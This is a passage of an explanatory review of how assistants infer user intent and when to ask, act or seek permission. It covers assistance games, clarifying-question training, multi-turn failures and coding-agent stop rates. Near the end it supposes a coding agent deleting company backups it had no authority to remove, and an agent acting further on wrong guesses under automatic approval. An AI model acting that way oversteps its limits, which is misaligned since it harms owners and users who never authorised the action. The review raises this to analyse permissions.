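2. She has left a subtask unfinished and moved to another part of the same task.
3. She has finished an interruption and returned to what she was doing before.
4. She has interrupted her task to start another one that Collagen knows.
5. She is pursuing a goal that Collagen does not know.

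Collagen stops at the first type of explanation that fits. If there is only one explanation of that type, Collagen adopts it without asking. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.

Suppose a crew preparing to divert must choose an airport and then calculate how much fuel they will have on arrival. Both subtasks include checking the fuel gauges. If the crew look up the weather and then check the gauges, they are probably still choosing an airport, though they may have started the fuel calculation early. Collagen assumes they are still choosing, because that explanation keeps them on their current subtask. But if they had no task under way, and the check could begin either a diversion or a plan to circle and wait, both explanations would involve starting a new task, so Collagen would ask which one they intended.

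A user can also announce a change of focus, for example by saying that she wants to stop working on something, and Collagen then follows her. To compare Collagen with a cautious program that asks about every ambiguity, Lesh and colleagues assumed that typical users stay on task for 90% of their actions and announce half of their unexpected shifts. They also assumed that another on-task explanation fits an action 10% of the time, a shift within the task 50% of the time, and an interruption 50% of the time. They left measuring these figures to future work.

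On these assumptions, the probability that a user is on task but could also have shifted her focus is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.6

The second factor must be the probability that no other on-task explanation fits, because using 0.1 there would give 0.07 rather than the 0.6 that Lesh and colleagues state. At 0.6, the cautious program would ask a needless question after about 60 of every 100 actions.

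If the other 10% of actions divide equally between shifts within the task and interruptions, as Lesh and colleagues assume, the same figures imply that Collagen would misread fewer than two actions in 100. Guessing is then better than asking unless one misreading is as bad as nearly 40 needless questions. So guessing is plausibly better for someone sorting email, but not for someone shutting down an engine. The misreading rate also depends on the user. It would be about 12 in 100 for someone who shifts focus on half of her actions and announces only a quarter of those shifts.

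Lesh and colleagues also left open how Collagen should recover from a wrong guess. Collagen uses its current interpretation to explain the next action, so one mistake can lead to others.

### When help is worth its cost

Helping a partner can set back one's own work, even when both share a goal. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are cooking for a dinner party. While making the main course, Alice learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. She thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is making mushroom puffs. Looking for him could ruin her own dish, so she has to weigh that risk against the chance that he needs the warning.

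Their program represents such beliefs as a tree of the recipes a partner might be using, with a probability for each choice. It uses the tree to decide whether to act for the partner, tell him something or ask him a question. In each case, it compares how well the whole plan would go with and without the help, and goes ahead if the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of helping. To value a question, it works out how its own plan would change after each possible answer, and weights the improvements by how likely those answers are.

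Kamar and colleagues tested these rules in 500 simulated games between two programs, which moved across a board of coloured squares by giving up chips of matching colours. One player could see hidden traps but not its partner's chips. That player could give its partner a chip or warn it about a trap, and the partner could ask about traps.

Giving chips by the rule worked better than giving them at random, but when the helper knew little about its partner's chips, the rule mostly did no better than never helping. Warnings were most useful when the player who saw the traps had a good model of its partner, because it could then tell which traps mattered. Questions did better when traps changed often, since the partner knew its own information was probably out of date. A player that wrongly expected the traps to change asked needlessly, while one that wrongly expected no change did not ask when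 it should have. An assistant that knows little about a user's needs may therefore do better to make it easy for the user to ask questions than to volunteer information.

The games had no human players, who may be slow to use help or may resent it. Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues (2015) noted that researchers had long assumed that robots should infer people's goals and help unasked, but had not systematically tested whether this improves teamwork. They report their own experiment in *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming*.

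Sixteen volunteers, mostly in their twenties, each completed one simulated rescue in an office building. They steered a robot using its cameras and worked with a second robot, Mary, which chose its own tasks. The team had to find two casualties, one of them critically injured, take them to medical rooms and fetch medical kits. The volunteers then treated the casualties by solving puzzles. All of them could tell Mary their current goal by pressing a key and choosing from a list. For half of them, Mary also used Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method to infer the goal from what it observed, including through two security cameras. If Mary inferred that a volunteer was carrying the critical casualty to a medical room, for example, it could stop searching and fetch a medical kit.

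This comes close to a direct comparison between inferring an intention and being told it. When Mary inferred goals, teams finished the whole task significantly faster, and the volunteers told Mary their goals much less often. But the teams did not treat the critical casualty significantly sooner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are good at setting priorities themselves, and may not have wanted to trust Mary with the most important job.

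The evidence on workload is unclear. Volunteers reported slightly more mental effort when Mary inferred their goals, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). They also solved the puzzles more accurately, which suggests that they had more attention to spare. The paper reports a p-value below 0.01 for the puzzles, but its test statistic gives about 0.049. That is only just significant, and it is weak evidence given 16 people and many comparisons.

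The volunteers clearly preferred Mary when it inferred their goals. But they had only a few possible goals, and the researchers note that some behaviour that could have misled Mary, such as driving to a medical room with nothing to deliver, did not occur. So it is hard to predict how much people would like a robot that guessed wrong more often.

### Guessing and letting the person correct

Sometimes the easiest way to learn a person's intention is to act on a guess and see whether she objects. In the diversion example, acting on a wrong guess had a utility of 0. If the crew could remove an unwanted route by pressing one button, that utility might rise to 0.4. Asking would then be best only at probabilities between 1/3 and 0.5, and at 0.52 the assistant should load the route. If the utility rose to 0.5, asking would not be better than both alternatives at any probability.

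Wallis (2022), in *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding*, describes a simple version for telephone booking systems. The system has a form for each thing it can do, such as booking a flight, with blanks for details such as the destination. As long as the caller's words fill a blank in the current form, the system assumes she still has the same goal. If she mentions the Waldorf Hotel while booking a flight, the system finds no blank for it and looks for a form that has one. It then tells her that she wants to book a room at the Waldorf and switches to that form, and she can correct it if it is wrong.

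The system doesn't have to consider every goal a caller might have, because it couldn't help with most of them. If no form fits, it says "Um..." and tries to find out what the caller wants. Wallis doesn't report how often the system guesses correctly or how often callers correct it. The method depends on the system announcing its guess, since callers can't correct a switch they don't know about.

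In deciding whether to ask a question, REVOIR takes into account whether the user can correct its answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous factual questions, comparing conversations that ended as soon as the assistant answered with conversations in which the simulated user could correct it. With a small language model, REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the only one that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. For many questions, REVOIR found that asking first had no advantage over answering and being corrected.

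People correct mistakes less reliably than simulated users do. The volunteers in the Lumière study took even wrong advice seriously, so an assistant should not treat silence as approval. An assistant can remove a route from a display, but some actions, such as an announcement to the passengers, can't be undone.

### Assistance games

So far, only the machine has done any calculating, but a person who knows that it is watching can choose actions that it will understand. An assistance game is a mathematical model of both sides, in which a person and an assistant act in the same situation and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under another name in 2016.

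Each player has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy can depend on her objective, θ. The assistant's can depend only on what it has observed. The best pair of policies maximises:

E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; θ)]

R is the reward at each step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the probability-weighted average over the possible objectives and events. The formula has no separate reward for asking questions or being easy to understand, so these are worthwhile only if they help the pair achieve the person's objective.

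In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which. Suppose, using invented values, that the shapes are equally likely, the right one is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.2. If the person first places a block that belongs to both shapes, the robot learns nothing about which shape is right. Guessing then has an expected reward of 0.5, while asking has an expected reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

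She could instead start with a block that belongs to only one shape, which shows the robot her goal and lets it finish without asking. If that block is slightly awkward to place first and reduces the payoff by 0.1, the pair get 0.9, and this is the best choice. If it reduces the payoff by 0.3, they get only 0.7 and would do better if she started with the easy block and the robot asked. The same calculation therefore determines both what she should do and whether the robot should ask.

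The robot can learn from her first block only if it knows what she would have done with the other goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains that what the robot learns depends on her whole policy rather than on the action alone. If she would have placed the same block first either way, the robot would be wrong to treat it as a sign of her goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes the problem as matching the person's rule for turning preferences into actions with the assistant's rule for turning the actions it sees into responses. Two people who have worked together for years may have matched their rules without noticing, but a new user and a robot have not.

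### AssistanceZero

Earlier researchers had mostly solved assistance games with about ten possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of the computer game Minecraft, where a person builds a house and the assistant does not know its design. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten kinds of block including air, and there are over 10^400 possible houses. The pair gain a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose one for each mistake.

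The researchers first tried a standard trial-and-error learning method, but the resulting assistant did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned that it lost fewer points by keeping still. Doing nothing is sensible for an assistant that can't predict what the person wants, but it makes the assistant useless.

AssistanceZero learns to predict separately from learning to act. A neural network predicts the rewards for possible actions and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare courses of action. The researchers trained it with a simulated person modelled on recordings of people, and tested it on houses that were not used in training. The simulated person completed 71% of the house alone, using 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80% and the simulated person took 158 building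 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build houses with and without help. Participants took significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They found it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human player. AssistanceZero dug out a foundation after watching a participant outline it. In another case, it built the walls too high, but when the participant removed one block, it learned from the correction and removed the rest of the extra layer without being told to.

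This is better evidence than a simulation that an assistant can help by acting under uncertainty, but the game strongly favoured guessing. The assistant could only move, place a block, remove a block or do nothing, so it could not ask questions. Removing a wrong block also restored the lost point, so a mistake wasted little more than time. The person knew exactly which house she wanted, whereas many people who ask for help do not. Fewer actions also may not mean less effort if a participant has to watch the assistant.

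Laidlaw and colleagues stress that such an assistant needs an accurate model of human behaviour. Even if it plans well, it may misread people who communicate differently from the simulated person it trained with.

### When the probabilities or utilities are wrong

Horvitz's rule gives the best choice only if its inputs are right. Suppose an assistant estimates a probability of 0.8 in cases where the user has the goal only 60% of the time. It will act, with an average utility of 0.60, although asking would have given 0.72. An error does no harm if it doesn't move the estimate across a threshold. For example, if the assistant estimates 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6, it would ask in either case. Designers therefore need to check the probabilities most carefully near the thresholds.

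Comparing an assistant's reported probabilities with what users go on to do shows whether those probabilities are accurate. LookOut collected this evidence by recording whether users opened their calendars soon after reading a message. But if the assistant opens the calendar first, it can't observe whether the user would have done so. Since it acts when it is most confident, it gets the least evidence about those cases.

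Utilities are harder to check because no later event reveals them. LookOut let users enter utilities or set the two thresholds directly, but a user who has never worked with an assistant may not know how much its questions will bother her. REVOIR uses the number of words in a question and its answer to estimate how much the question will burden the user. Longer questions take more effort, but a pilot may find a two-word question on final approach more disruptive than a paragraph-long one during cruise.

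The person may also be unable to rank the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a customer who uses an assistant because she does not know how to find a better course of action. Asking her which option she wants would not help much, since the best one may be something she has never considered. The assistant may learn more by proposing a specific option and seeing how she reacts. But an assistance game normally assumes that she already has a definite objective for the assistant to discover.

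### When the goal is not on the list

An assistant can also calculate correctly from a list of goals that leaves out the right one. In the earlier fuel leak case, the request for a repair hangar raised the probability of a weather diversion to 0.69. With the original utilities, the assistant would ask rather than act on this estimate, which prevents an immediate mistake.

The crew's answer does not fix the problem, though. When they say no, the assistant removes the weather diversion and rescales the other two probabilities, which makes continuing to the destination the most likely goal, at 0.64. If it asks about that goal and they say no again, only a diversion for a sick passenger is left, with a probability of 1. The assistant therefore does not ask before loading a route to an airport with a hospital.

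An open question, such as "What do you need?", would have revealed the leak at once. But REVOIR and the program that Kamar and colleagues built calculate a question's value from the answers they predict, and no listed goal would lead to an answer about fuel. They therefore undervalue open questions when the person's goal is not listed, which is when those questions would help most.

A designer can reduce the problem by adding "something else" to the list. Suppose this option has a prior of 0.05, and crews with an unlisted goal look up the weather 30% of the time and then ask about a hangar 2% of the time. After the hangar request, "something else" would have a probability of 0.47 and a weather diversion 0.36, so the assistant would have good reason to ask an open question. But the designer has to guess how likely each action is when the goal is unlisted. If the guesses are too low, the assistant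 will again be confident about the wrong goal, and if they are too high, it will keep asking people what they want when it already has a good idea.

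## How language-model assistants work out what a user wants

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the models further on people's judgments of their replies. The user states a request in ordinary words, and the model replies to the interpretation its training has made most likely. Nobody gives the assistant a list of possible goals, so it can't fail in quite the way the diversion assistant did.

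### A reading without a plan library

Suppose someone types "What time is the football on tonight?" The model uses these words, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the company that runs the service to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It doesn't have to list or compare the possible intentions first. If a reply about American football is the most probable continuation, the model settles on that reading by writing the reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) shows GPT-4 and Gemini both assuming one meaning of "football" in this way.

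Training therefore replaces the plan libraries and hand-set probabilities of earlier systems. It covers far more goals than any designer could write down, and most requests are ordinary enough that the most likely reading is right. But nobody can look up the probability that the model gave to the other reading, as a designer could with the airline crew's table. The model is also limited to the evidence it receives. In a typed conversation, it can use the fire in Blaylock's burning room if somebody describes it, but it can't see a user glance at a bare wrist.

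A model that is unsure what a user wants can answer one interpretation of the request, answer several, state the assumption it is making, or ask for clarification. Until recently, models rarely asked clarifying questions.

### Why rating single replies rewards answering

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two possible replies to the same message, and developers train the model to write replies like the ones raters prefer. The raters usually judge each reply without seeing the conversation that would follow.

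If six of ten raters judging replies to the football question mean association football and four mean American football, an answer about association football gives six of them what they wanted. A clarifying question gives none of them a kick-off time, so it looks less helpful, although it would have led to the right answer for all ten. Zhang and colleagues speculated that this explains why models presume an interpretation, but they did not examine the data that companies had used.

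They proposed rating a reply by what happens next. If the model asks a question, each user answers it, sees the model's next reply and judges that. The score is:

score = users who end up with the answer they expected / all users

In the football example, the direct answer scores 0.6, and the question scores 1 if the model then gives the right time. If all ten users had meant the same game, both would score 1, and the method breaks ties in favour of answering. It ignores the inconvenience of a question in every other case, so a question that helps one user in a hundred would beat an answer that suits the other 99. The expected-utility rule would usually favour the answer.

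Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on short factual questions, using three small models and simulated users. The figures below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after learning from example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
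| Always asks, with further training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with further training on what happens next | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with training on what happens next | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on later turns clearly produced better clarifying questions than training on single replies, but it did much less to teach a model when to ask them. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so for 56% of the questions it was given. Its choices agreed with people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate.

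Some of the improvement may also have come from hints. GPT-4 played the user and had access to the expected answer, which real users seldom know. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply could still point towards it. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was supposedly no ambiguity to remove.

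### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea from short questions to longer tasks such as writing a document or a program. For each reply the model might give, their training method simulates how the conversation could continue, with another language model playing the user. It then averages a reward over those continuations:

reward = success at the task + engagement − a penalty for length

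A programming task succeeds if the final program passes its tests. Another language model judges how engaging the conversation was, and the penalty grows with the amount of text the user reads and writes. The researchers tried looking one, two and three turns ahead, and considered two a good balance between results and computing time.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words such as "the", neither of which the user had requested. The simulated user corrects these assumptions, but the final program still fails. The retrained model first asks which method of splitting the user prefers and how the program should handle errors, and its final program passes every test. If only the first replies were rated, the full program would score higher than the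 questions.

Wu and colleagues report that their method improved performance by an average of 18.5% across three kinds of task, compared with the best alternative, the same model instructed to be proactive. The absolute gains are modest. For example, the share of working programs rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of difficult mathematics problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The model they retrained, Llama 3.1 8B, was small, and these tasks were hard for it.

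They also tested whether the retrained model would ask for clarification in a different task, answering questions about a passage. It did so on 52.84% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.44% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.32% of the clear questions directly, while GPT-4o answered 95.60%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, the retrained model would ask for clarification on about 30 of every 100 questions, and only about five of those 30 would be ambiguous. Training on later turns made the model ask much more often, but only somewhat improved its ability to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones.

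In an experiment, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to be proactive, or the retrained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the retrained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. The proactive instruction worked less well than retraining, and one participant complained that the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". The workers had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, which suits a model trained for long conversations. People who want one paragraph and can leave after the first reply might have less patience with questions.

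### When the details arrive one at a time

A user may state her goal clearly but leave out details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the user supplies those details later. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. The first piece always stated the overall goal, and a simulated user then revealed at most one more piece with each message.

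One instruction is about Jay, who is making snowballs. The user first asks how long until he is ready. She then mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will answer three hours. Next she adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. That is eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, and the model has to replace its earlier answer.

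The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times for each instruction, and produced over 200,000 conversations. For comparison, they gave each model the original instruction and a version with all the pieces in a single message. The models performed about 95% as well with the single message as with the original, so splitting up the wording did little harm. When the pieces came one at a time, performance fell by 39% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models tested, wrote a correct database query 97.3% of the time from the full instruction, 94.9% from the pieces in one message and 43.8% from the pieces in sequence.

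Most of this loss came from inconsistency. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. So a model could often do the task under these conditions in one run and fail it in another. The two models in the test that reasoned at length before answering did no better. Laban and colleagues point out that these models' replies were longer, and that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

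In a further test, the simulated user repeated every piece in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1. It scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message at the start. It had the same information in both cases, so the remaining gap must have come from the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers. Carberry's TRACK ran a similar risk because it also built on its own earlier conclusions. A user can remedy this by collecting everything she has said and pasting it into a new conversation.

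Models scored lower when they answered early. On the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is consistent with early guesses misleading the model, but the experiment did not control when the models answered, so conversations with early and late answers may have differed in other ways. Each conversation also ended as soon as an answer was correct, which could make successful first attempts appear later in the conversation.

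These simulated users were patient and eventually supplied everything the model needed, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse. That is plausible, but a real user can also explain what is wrong with an answer, while these users mostly moved on to the next piece of information.

### Programming tasks with missing details

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, so it acts on its interpretation of a request instead of just replying. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents notice that a request is incomplete. They had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each of 500 real problem reports from software projects. An agent then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

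When the researchers told the agents that they must ask questions, success rates were up to 74% higher than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Both could question the same user, so the difference lay in what they asked and how they used the answers.

In another experiment, the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions. They received complete and vague reports at random, with instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows how often they failed to ask about a vague report and how often they asked about a complete one.

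| Model | Missed, if told it may ask | Needless, if told it may ask | Missed, if told that asking is critical | Needless, if told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

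Stronger encouragement mostly changed how often the models asked questions, without making them much better at choosing when to ask. Llama went from asking questions on roughly half of the reports to nearly all of them, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures, and that result may overstate its ability, because the summaries were much shorter than the full reports and lacked their code and error messages. An agent could do well by learning that short reports are vague, which would not help with a long report that omits one crucial fact.

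The best agents, the Claude Sonnet models, also explored the project's files first and then asked about what they could not find there, such as how the program should behave. When the researchers forced Qwen to ask questions, it asked about six per problem, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's four, but obtained only slightly more information. Some of Qwen's questions were about details it could have found in the code. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem would not know. A question is useful only if the user can answer it and the agent can't easily find the answer some other way.

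Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. The problem reports were also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training, and Qwen sometimes filled in missing facts from prior knowledge. This makes not asking questions look more effective than it would be on a company's private code, which the model would not have seen in training.

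### Medical advice to the public

The clearest evidence from real users concerns health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain were given written medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their normal methods, such as a search engine.

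When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave its opinion. One participant with a gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains that could last an hour, made him vomit and seemed to follow takeaway meals. He did not say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and he gave that as his answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.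 In the other nine, the participant never provided the missing facts.

In each of those nine conversations, the person left something out, but the omission would have done no harm if the model had asked the right question. Doctors expect patients to leave things out, because patients don't know which details matter, and taking a history is the doctor's job. If the assistant's job is the same, the assistant is responsible for most of this part of the failure. The experiment can't show how much better people would have done with a model that took a proper history, since no group had one.

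At least as much of the loss came after the model made its suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users included one in their answers. The models averaged 94.9% when working alone, which suggests that roughly 30 percentage points were lost before the model made its suggestions and another 30 between those suggestions and the user's answer. Better questions could recover some of the first loss. The second loss has more to do with how the models presented their advice, since they often mentioned several conditions, some of them wrong, and left the user to choose.

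These people plainly wanted to find out what was wrong and what to do about it. The models did not misread this goal, but they lacked facts about the symptoms. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that assistants need to ask for missing information, but weaker evidence about how well they recognise intentions.

It also casts doubt on experiments with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the participants, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Nearly all the other figures for clarifying questions, including those for REVOIR, come from similar simulations.

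### Which findings still hold for newer models

None of these three experiments included a model released in 2026. Laban and colleagues' newest models were from early 2025, Vijayvargiya and colleagues' were from the middle of that year, and the medical experiment used even older models. The 39% drop is best read as a result for models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may well show a smaller drop.

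Some models now ask questions without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about more than half of the vague reports when its instructions only allowed it to. Developers and researchers have also begun to train models to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information make programming tasks fail and rewards a model for asking about those, much as REVOIR chooses questions by their value.

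Newer results still show a weakness in interviewing. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models with eight experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The experts scored 4.25 for professionalism in interviewing, which includes gathering information efficiently and purposefully, while the best model scored 3.72. Yet the best models beat the experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 to 2.54) and suitability of treatment (3.48 to 2.96). On these ratings, the best models were worse than the experts at gathering information but better at using it. However, the experts led the strongest specialist medical model by 37 percentage points on the objective measures of clinical skill, so the models' high ratings for diagnosis deserve some caution.

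The finding that people leave things out of their requests is the least likely to become outdated, because it is about users, and a better model can only compensate for what they omit.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it.

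People who had used Claude Code about ten times interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Someone who approves every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, but someone who has given permission in advance has to interrupt, so the higher interruption rate does not mean that the agent understood experienced users less well.

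| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
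| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

In nearly half of its stops (35% plus 13%), the agent was trying to find out what the user wanted. Most of the time it did this by offering a choice between approaches, which is often easier to answer than an open question. Relatively few interruptions came from users who had changed their minds, and more came from users who knew something the agent didn't.

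These figures show that a widely used agent asks questions, and asks more when a task is harder, but not that it asks at the right times. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have prompted others. Claude also did the sorting into categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check the results. Programmers can test an agent's work quickly. People in fields where testing is slower may need to interrupt at different times, or may find it harder to know when to.

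### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both cover wishes a user has not stated. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model to look beyond the literal words to the intent behind them, without making unfounded assumptions. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. It should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would do too much harm.

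Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes what the user wants right now from the purpose behind it and from standards she would take for granted, such as staying in the programming language she is already using. It says the model should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word meaning "happy" may want several suggestions, while someone who asks for help making her essay flow better probably does not want new arguments in it. If the model notices another bug while fixing one, it should point it out but need not fix it. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, the model should ask the user what she means.

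The two documents give mostly the same guidance, but OpenAI's has a clearer default of trying first. That is sensible if the user can easily correct a wrong guess, but Laban and colleagues' results suggest that a model may keep relying on its first attempt even after the user has corrected it. Anthropic's document leaves more to the model's judgment, which makes it harder to check whether the model has followed the guidance. For long unsupervised tasks, Anthropic tells the model to avoid waiting idly, for example by making choices the user can reverse, and to take particular care before destructive actions.

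Both documents describe the same kind of trade-off as Horvitz's rule, but neither gives probabilities or thresholds. They describe how the companies want a model to behave, and it may not behave that way. In the programming experiment, most models asked questions at the wrong times even when explicitly told that questions were critical.

### Knowing what a user wants and having permission to do it

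An assistant can identify a user's intention correctly and still have no right to act on it. Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to free some space on her company's server. The agent finds a large folder of old backups and infers that she would want it deleted. Even if the inference is right, the backups belong to the company, and she may not have the authority to delete them. In that case, more evidence about what she wants would not help, because someone else has to give permission.

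A user may give an agent full access to her files, including permission to delete them, but want it to work in only one folder. Access shows what an agent can do, and sometimes what it is allowed to do, but it is poor evidence of what the user intends.

Claude Code handles permission and clarification separately. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder it started in, and it asks for clarification as needed. In Anthropic's figures, requests for access or approval made up 23% of the agent's stops. If a user turns on automatic approval, requests for approval largely disappear, but the agent has no more information about what the user wants. It can then act further on a wrong guess before anybody notices. This could do more harm than the Office Assistant's wrong guesses, which wasted a moment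 of the user's attention, because the agent could overwrite a day's work.

A request for approval can also reveal a misunderstanding. If the agent asks whether it may delete the backups, the employee can reply that she only meant the temporary files. This works only if she reads the request. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row may approve the next without looking, which is the complacency that the SPECTRA experiments hinted at. Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval for every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but people do tend to stop checking.

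Both developers' documents treat permission as a separate matter. OpenAI's tells the model to stay within an agreed scope, which covers the smaller goals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause. Anthropic's tells Claude to keep to what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to avoid high-stakes actions that they would prohibit if asked. That last rule relies on inference, but only to restrict what the model does. If the agent can tell that the company would object to losing its backups, that is reason enough to leave them alone, but a guess that the company would not mind does not give it permission to delete them.

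A model may not follow written rules, so developers can also enforce permissions from outside the model, by withholding a password or blocking a command. These measures work even when the model has completely misunderstood the user, but a block on deletions also stops the ones the user wants.
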